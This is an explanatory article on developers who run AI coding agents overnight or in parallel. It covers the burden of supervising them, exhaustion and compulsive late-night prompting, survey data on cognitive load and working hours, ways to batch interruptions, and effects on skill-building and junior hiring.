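A developer who leaves agents running spends less of the day writing code and more of it writing instructions and judging results. For some people this removes the dullest parts of the job. But some developers say they are exhausted before lunch or can't stop prompting at night.

### Instructions in the evening, results in the morning

In *My AI Adoption Journey*, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto (2026) describes spending the last 30 minutes of each day starting agents, when he is usually too tired to program well. He has them survey software libraries, try out vague ideas that he doesn't expect to release, and sort bug reports and pull requests, though he doesn't let them reply to anyone. Most finish in under half an hour and are idle for the rest of the night. In the morning he picks out the issues that an agent will almost certainly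 solve, and one agent works through them in the background while he programs by hand.

In Jamon Holmgren's "Night Shift" method, agents do more of the coding overnight. In the podcast episode *RNR 361*, Holmgren and Heinze (2026) discuss how Holmgren thinks through the system by day while agents run overnight. Plannotator, a vendor that promotes a team version of the method, says he writes and approves detailed specifications before he leaves, then reviews the code and documentation the next morning.

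At the company Conveo, an agent also prepares the morning check. Conveo's *Nightwatch* describes starting a review agent on a developer's laptop. The developer then tries out the product with a generated test plan beside it, and can pin a note to anything on the page that looks wrong.

A developer may spend the morning checking what agents produced overnight and keep little of it. Zack Proser, who works at the software company WorkOS, says in *Your Attention Is the Bottleneck, Not Your Agents* (2026) that he has agents produce content overnight and merges only a small fraction of it.

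In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani says this work requires writing clear specifications, splitting up tasks and verifying output. A developer would once have fixed the rounding bug in the online shop by finding the faulty line and changing it. To hand the job to an agent overnight, the developer has to decide whether discounts round per item or per order, which tests must pass, and which files the agent may not touch. The agent does the searching and debugging, so the developer gets less practice at both.

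### Work in the pauses

Starting an agent takes so little time that people do it in moments when they used to rest. LeadDev's *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026) describes a workplace study in which staff prompted AI during lunch and just before leaving their desks, so it could work while they were away.

The researchers, Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, published their preliminary findings in *Harvard Business Review*. They studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025 and observed work there two days a week, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* Ye told Counts in an interview for Berkeley's business school that she also sat in on meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews.

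Ye and Ranganathan found that work had intensified in three ways:

- **Pauses:** People sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the day had fewer natural stopping points.
- **Multitasking:** They kept several jobs going at once, for example by running agents in the background while they reviewed code or attended meetings.
- **Scope:** They took on work that would once have belonged to a colleague or that nobody would have attempted. Engineers then had to coach colleagues who had started to program with AI, and review their code.

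People took on this extra work without being told to. Ye was surprised that they described a sense of momentum in individual moments with AI, but often said they felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. She warns that employers may come to expect the extra effort.

The study is based on observation and interviews at one company, with no comparison group, and includes staff who used AI for work other than programming. It is therefore better evidence of how AI can fill up a day than of how often that happens.

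*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) measured working time at one company from the times when developers opened pull requests, saved code and wrote reviews:

| Activity per developer | Before adopting AI | After |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Active days per month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Active weekend days per month | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Share of activity far outside usual hours | 7% | 11% |

The time between a developer's first and last recorded activity of the day also grew by about 40 minutes, or roughly ten hours over a month of 15 active days. But these figures overstate any change in working hours, because a developer who opens more pull requests leaves more timestamps even when working the same hours. Developers produced more mainly by opening more pull requests per day, and extra active days explain at most about a fifth of the increase.

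LeadDev cites two larger datasets. Multitudes, which sells software for analysing engineering work, tracked more than 500 developers and found that those using AI made 19.6% more commits outside their usual hours. That count could include commits an agent made overnight while the developer slept. ActivTrak, which studied 163,638 employees in all kinds of jobs, linked AI to a 46% rise in productive hours on Saturdays and 58% on Sundays. A large percentage increase can still be a small amount of time. In the single-company study, for example, weekend work doubled from about one day every three months to two days.

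### Why several agents are hard to supervise

Suppose an agent needs its owner's attention once every 40 minutes. Each time, the owner spends two minutes answering and five more getting back into their own work. One agent takes about ten minutes of every hour, and three take about 32. Six would take 63 minutes an hour, which is impossible.

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 experienced users of parallel agents at Microsoft Research. Most worked with two to four sessions at a time, typically three. They had generally started a second session to fill the time spent waiting for the first. One recalled an old joke about programmers who can relax because their code is compiling, but said that now, with five or six agents running, he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

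All 14 found supervision a burden. After concentrating on another window, one couldn't remember what they had told the agent in the first. Several discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer nobody had given. People who divided the work badly also lost time, and one found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after the other.

The interviewees came from one research organisation, and the researchers sought out people who ran many sessions. But 16 other developers, most with less experience of parallel agents, reported similar problems in a survey. Fourteen found switching between sessions mentally taxing, and 11 had missed changes in an agent's status.

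A developer whose agent runs overnight can answer its questions together in the morning, but then has to reconstruct decisions the agent made hours earlier. With several agents, the developer has to recover the context of several jobs before starting any new work.

### Exhaustion and late nights

Proser describes himself as "completely fried" at the end of a day with agents, despite getting more done than ever. He also cites Willison as exhausted by 11 a.m. after running four agents in parallel. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, quotes the software engineer Francesco Bonacci, who warns of "vibe coding paralysis", in which agents free up time to think of new ideas, the developer hands those to more agents, and half-finished projects pile up.

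Other developers have trouble stopping. In Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, Quentin Rousseau, co-founder of the software company Rootly, compares ordinary hard work to running a marathon and managing agents to watching a gripping television series: "One tires you out and the other keeps you up all night." Yegge, whose agents work all night on his video game, calls AI coding "genuinely addictive" and has described suddenly falling asleep after long sessions.

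LeadDev's *The “just one more prompt” era is here* (2026) describes a security architect named Chuck who spends much of his free time building tools he has wanted for 27 years. He often works into the early hours and sometimes drives to a remote corner of the company car park for a nap. Naz Avo, who runs a software start-up, skipped sleep because he hadn't used up his daily limits and felt he was "leaving potential on the table".

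Bhavin Sheth, another founder, explains that he used to stop when he got stuck, and now he rarely gets stuck. Several developers compare prompting to a slot machine because good results arrive unpredictably. Competition may be just as important. Chuck fears that someone else will build his best idea within a few months.

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026) reports that, in a researcher's self-experiment, long periods of developing software with agents led to obsessive use, physical strain and less attention to personal relationships. That is a single case, and LeadDev's article is based on interviews with nearly a dozen people, so neither shows how common such problems are.

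Most of these people were prompting agents through the night rather than leaving them to run. In principle, an agent that can work alone for eight hours should let its owner go to bed, but it is not known whether longer runs reduce the temptation to keep checking.

### Relief from dull work

Agents can also make the day easier. Hashimoto says he most likes being able to concentrate on tasks he loves while an agent does the others adequately. Alon Sabi, a developer whom LeadDev interviewed, admits that he goes to bed later because of agents. But he spends less time typing out functions, so he can plan the next stage of a project while walking outside.

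In a survey at one company, reported in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 51% of technical staff who used agents said that agents had lowered their cognitive load, and 31% said that agents had raised it. The change in load was almost unrelated to the hours people thought they had saved, so saving time doesn't necessarily make work less tiring. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired."

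In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 49 of 198 developers agreed both that agents made coding more enjoyable and that agents made their work less satisfying. Half the developers said they sometimes accepted code without fully understanding it, to save time rewriting it, and 46% feared having to answer for code that they didn't understand or no longer considered their own. Developers who found supervising agents more demanding tended to report more strain, although a stressful job could also make supervision feel harder.

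The term "brain fry" comes from *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. The paper defines it as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the AI users said they had experienced it, and that people overseeing several agents were among those most at risk. Using AI to replace routine tasks could reduce the problem.

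Workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Rogelberg. Their self-reported productivity also fell sharply when they used four or more AI tools. The drop at four tools isn't a limit on agents, because a developer running five Claude Code sessions is using one tool. The survey also covers many occupations besides programming.

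Broader surveys show that people can like AI and still be unhappy at work. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 62% of respondents had a favourable view of AI tools, but only 22% said they were happy at work and 33% said they were not. A difficult job market may explain much of that unhappiness. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) reports that half of its respondents feel more capable and confident because of AI, while the other half are less sure of their value.

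The time savings may also be shrinking. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% reported noticeably less friction than before AI. Developers may have become used to the tools and now compare their work with last year's rather than with working by hand. None of these surveys separates developers who leave agents unattended from those who work alongside them.

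### Fewer interruptions

Hashimoto runs one agent at a time and turns off its notifications. He checks on it during natural breaks, so he decides when to switch tasks. In February he had an agent running for 10% to 20% of a normal working day, although his goal was to have one running all the time.

Fixed review times work in a similar way. Builder Methods' *This agent loop runs itself* recommends sessions of two to twenty minutes for approving work and leaving comments. Ye suggests that teams batch non-urgent updates and protect time for concentrated work. Holloran's orchestrator collects questions for him in a numbered list so he can answer them together.

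Batching questions saves the developer time but leaves agents idle. If the owner of six agents checks them once an hour, answering six questions takes 12 minutes and returning to other work takes five, for a total of 17 minutes instead of 63. But an agent that gets stuck after 40 minutes then waits 20 for an answer, so it is idle for a third of the time. This is usually a good trade because an idle agent costs little and a developer's time is expensive. These figures hold only if the developer can answer a saved question as quickly as a fresh one.

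Agent products could take on some of this work. Bui and Evangelopoulos propose that agents record how developers respond to messages and use this to decide when to interrupt. Proser already has Claude Code search Slack for requests that need him, because he estimates an 80% chance of getting distracted if he looks himself. He also connected Claude Code to a ring that tracks his sleep. After a bad night, Claude Code suggests doing only the first part of a project, and he jokes that he overrules it.

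Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot, a more elaborate tool that plans which tasks can run together, keeps a summary of each session, and shows on a dashboard which agents are working, finished or waiting. Sixteen developers had 20 minutes to complete six tasks with it, and the same time for six similar tasks without it. They completed an average of 5.7 tasks with the tool and 4.2 without. On a seven-point scale, their rating for noticing when an agent needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2 with the tool, and their rating for the effort of keeping track fell from 4.6 to 2.8.

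Participants' sense of control and their confidence in steering the agents barely changed. The tool also encouraged them to run about one more agent at a time, which could use up some of the attention it saved. Nobody had to review or merge the code, so the study excluded much of the work developers face the morning after an overnight run. Part of the gain may have come from the short video on managing parallel agents that participants watched before using the tool.

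The usual remedy for late nights is a fixed time to stop. Sheth set one, and Avo now closes his laptop by 6 p.m. Avo says he makes better decisions the next day and his work hasn't suffered.

### Skills and junior developers

People can finish a programming task with an agent and learn little from it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of students, found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding of the code. *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites a controlled study in which developers who had used AI scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test than those who had done the same tasks without it. Developers who delegated all the coding to AI learned least.

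How people use AI seems to matter. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) attributes the 17% result to Anthropic and adds that people who used AI to ask about concepts scored above 65%. These studies measure what people learn from particular tasks, so they don't show that experienced developers lose skills over years of running agents. But an overnight run is close to full delegation, and the developer isn't there to ask questions while the agent works.

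Hashimoto thinks he gives up building skills in the tasks he hands over but keeps building them in the work he does himself. He worries more about juniors who don't yet understand the fundamentals. Proser advises people not to delegate work they can't do themselves, since he relies on his own years of experience to spot an agent's mistakes. Beginners who follow this advice would have little work to give an agent overnight.

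Junior developers may also have fewer jobs in which to learn. *Vibe Coding*, a review published in 2026, cites payroll research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell about 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* reports that employment of older developers at the same firms grew 6% to 12%, so general trouble there can't easily explain the fall among younger ones.

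Overnight agents can't explain most of the decline either. It began more than two years before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and the data end before unattended runs became common. Companies may have cut junior hiring because of earlier AI tools, because they expected better ones, or because they had hired too many beginners during the pandemic. According to the review, companies that stop hiring juniors now will have no senior developers in five to ten years. A 20% fall is far from a complete stop, but it could still leave fewer people able to judge what agents produce.
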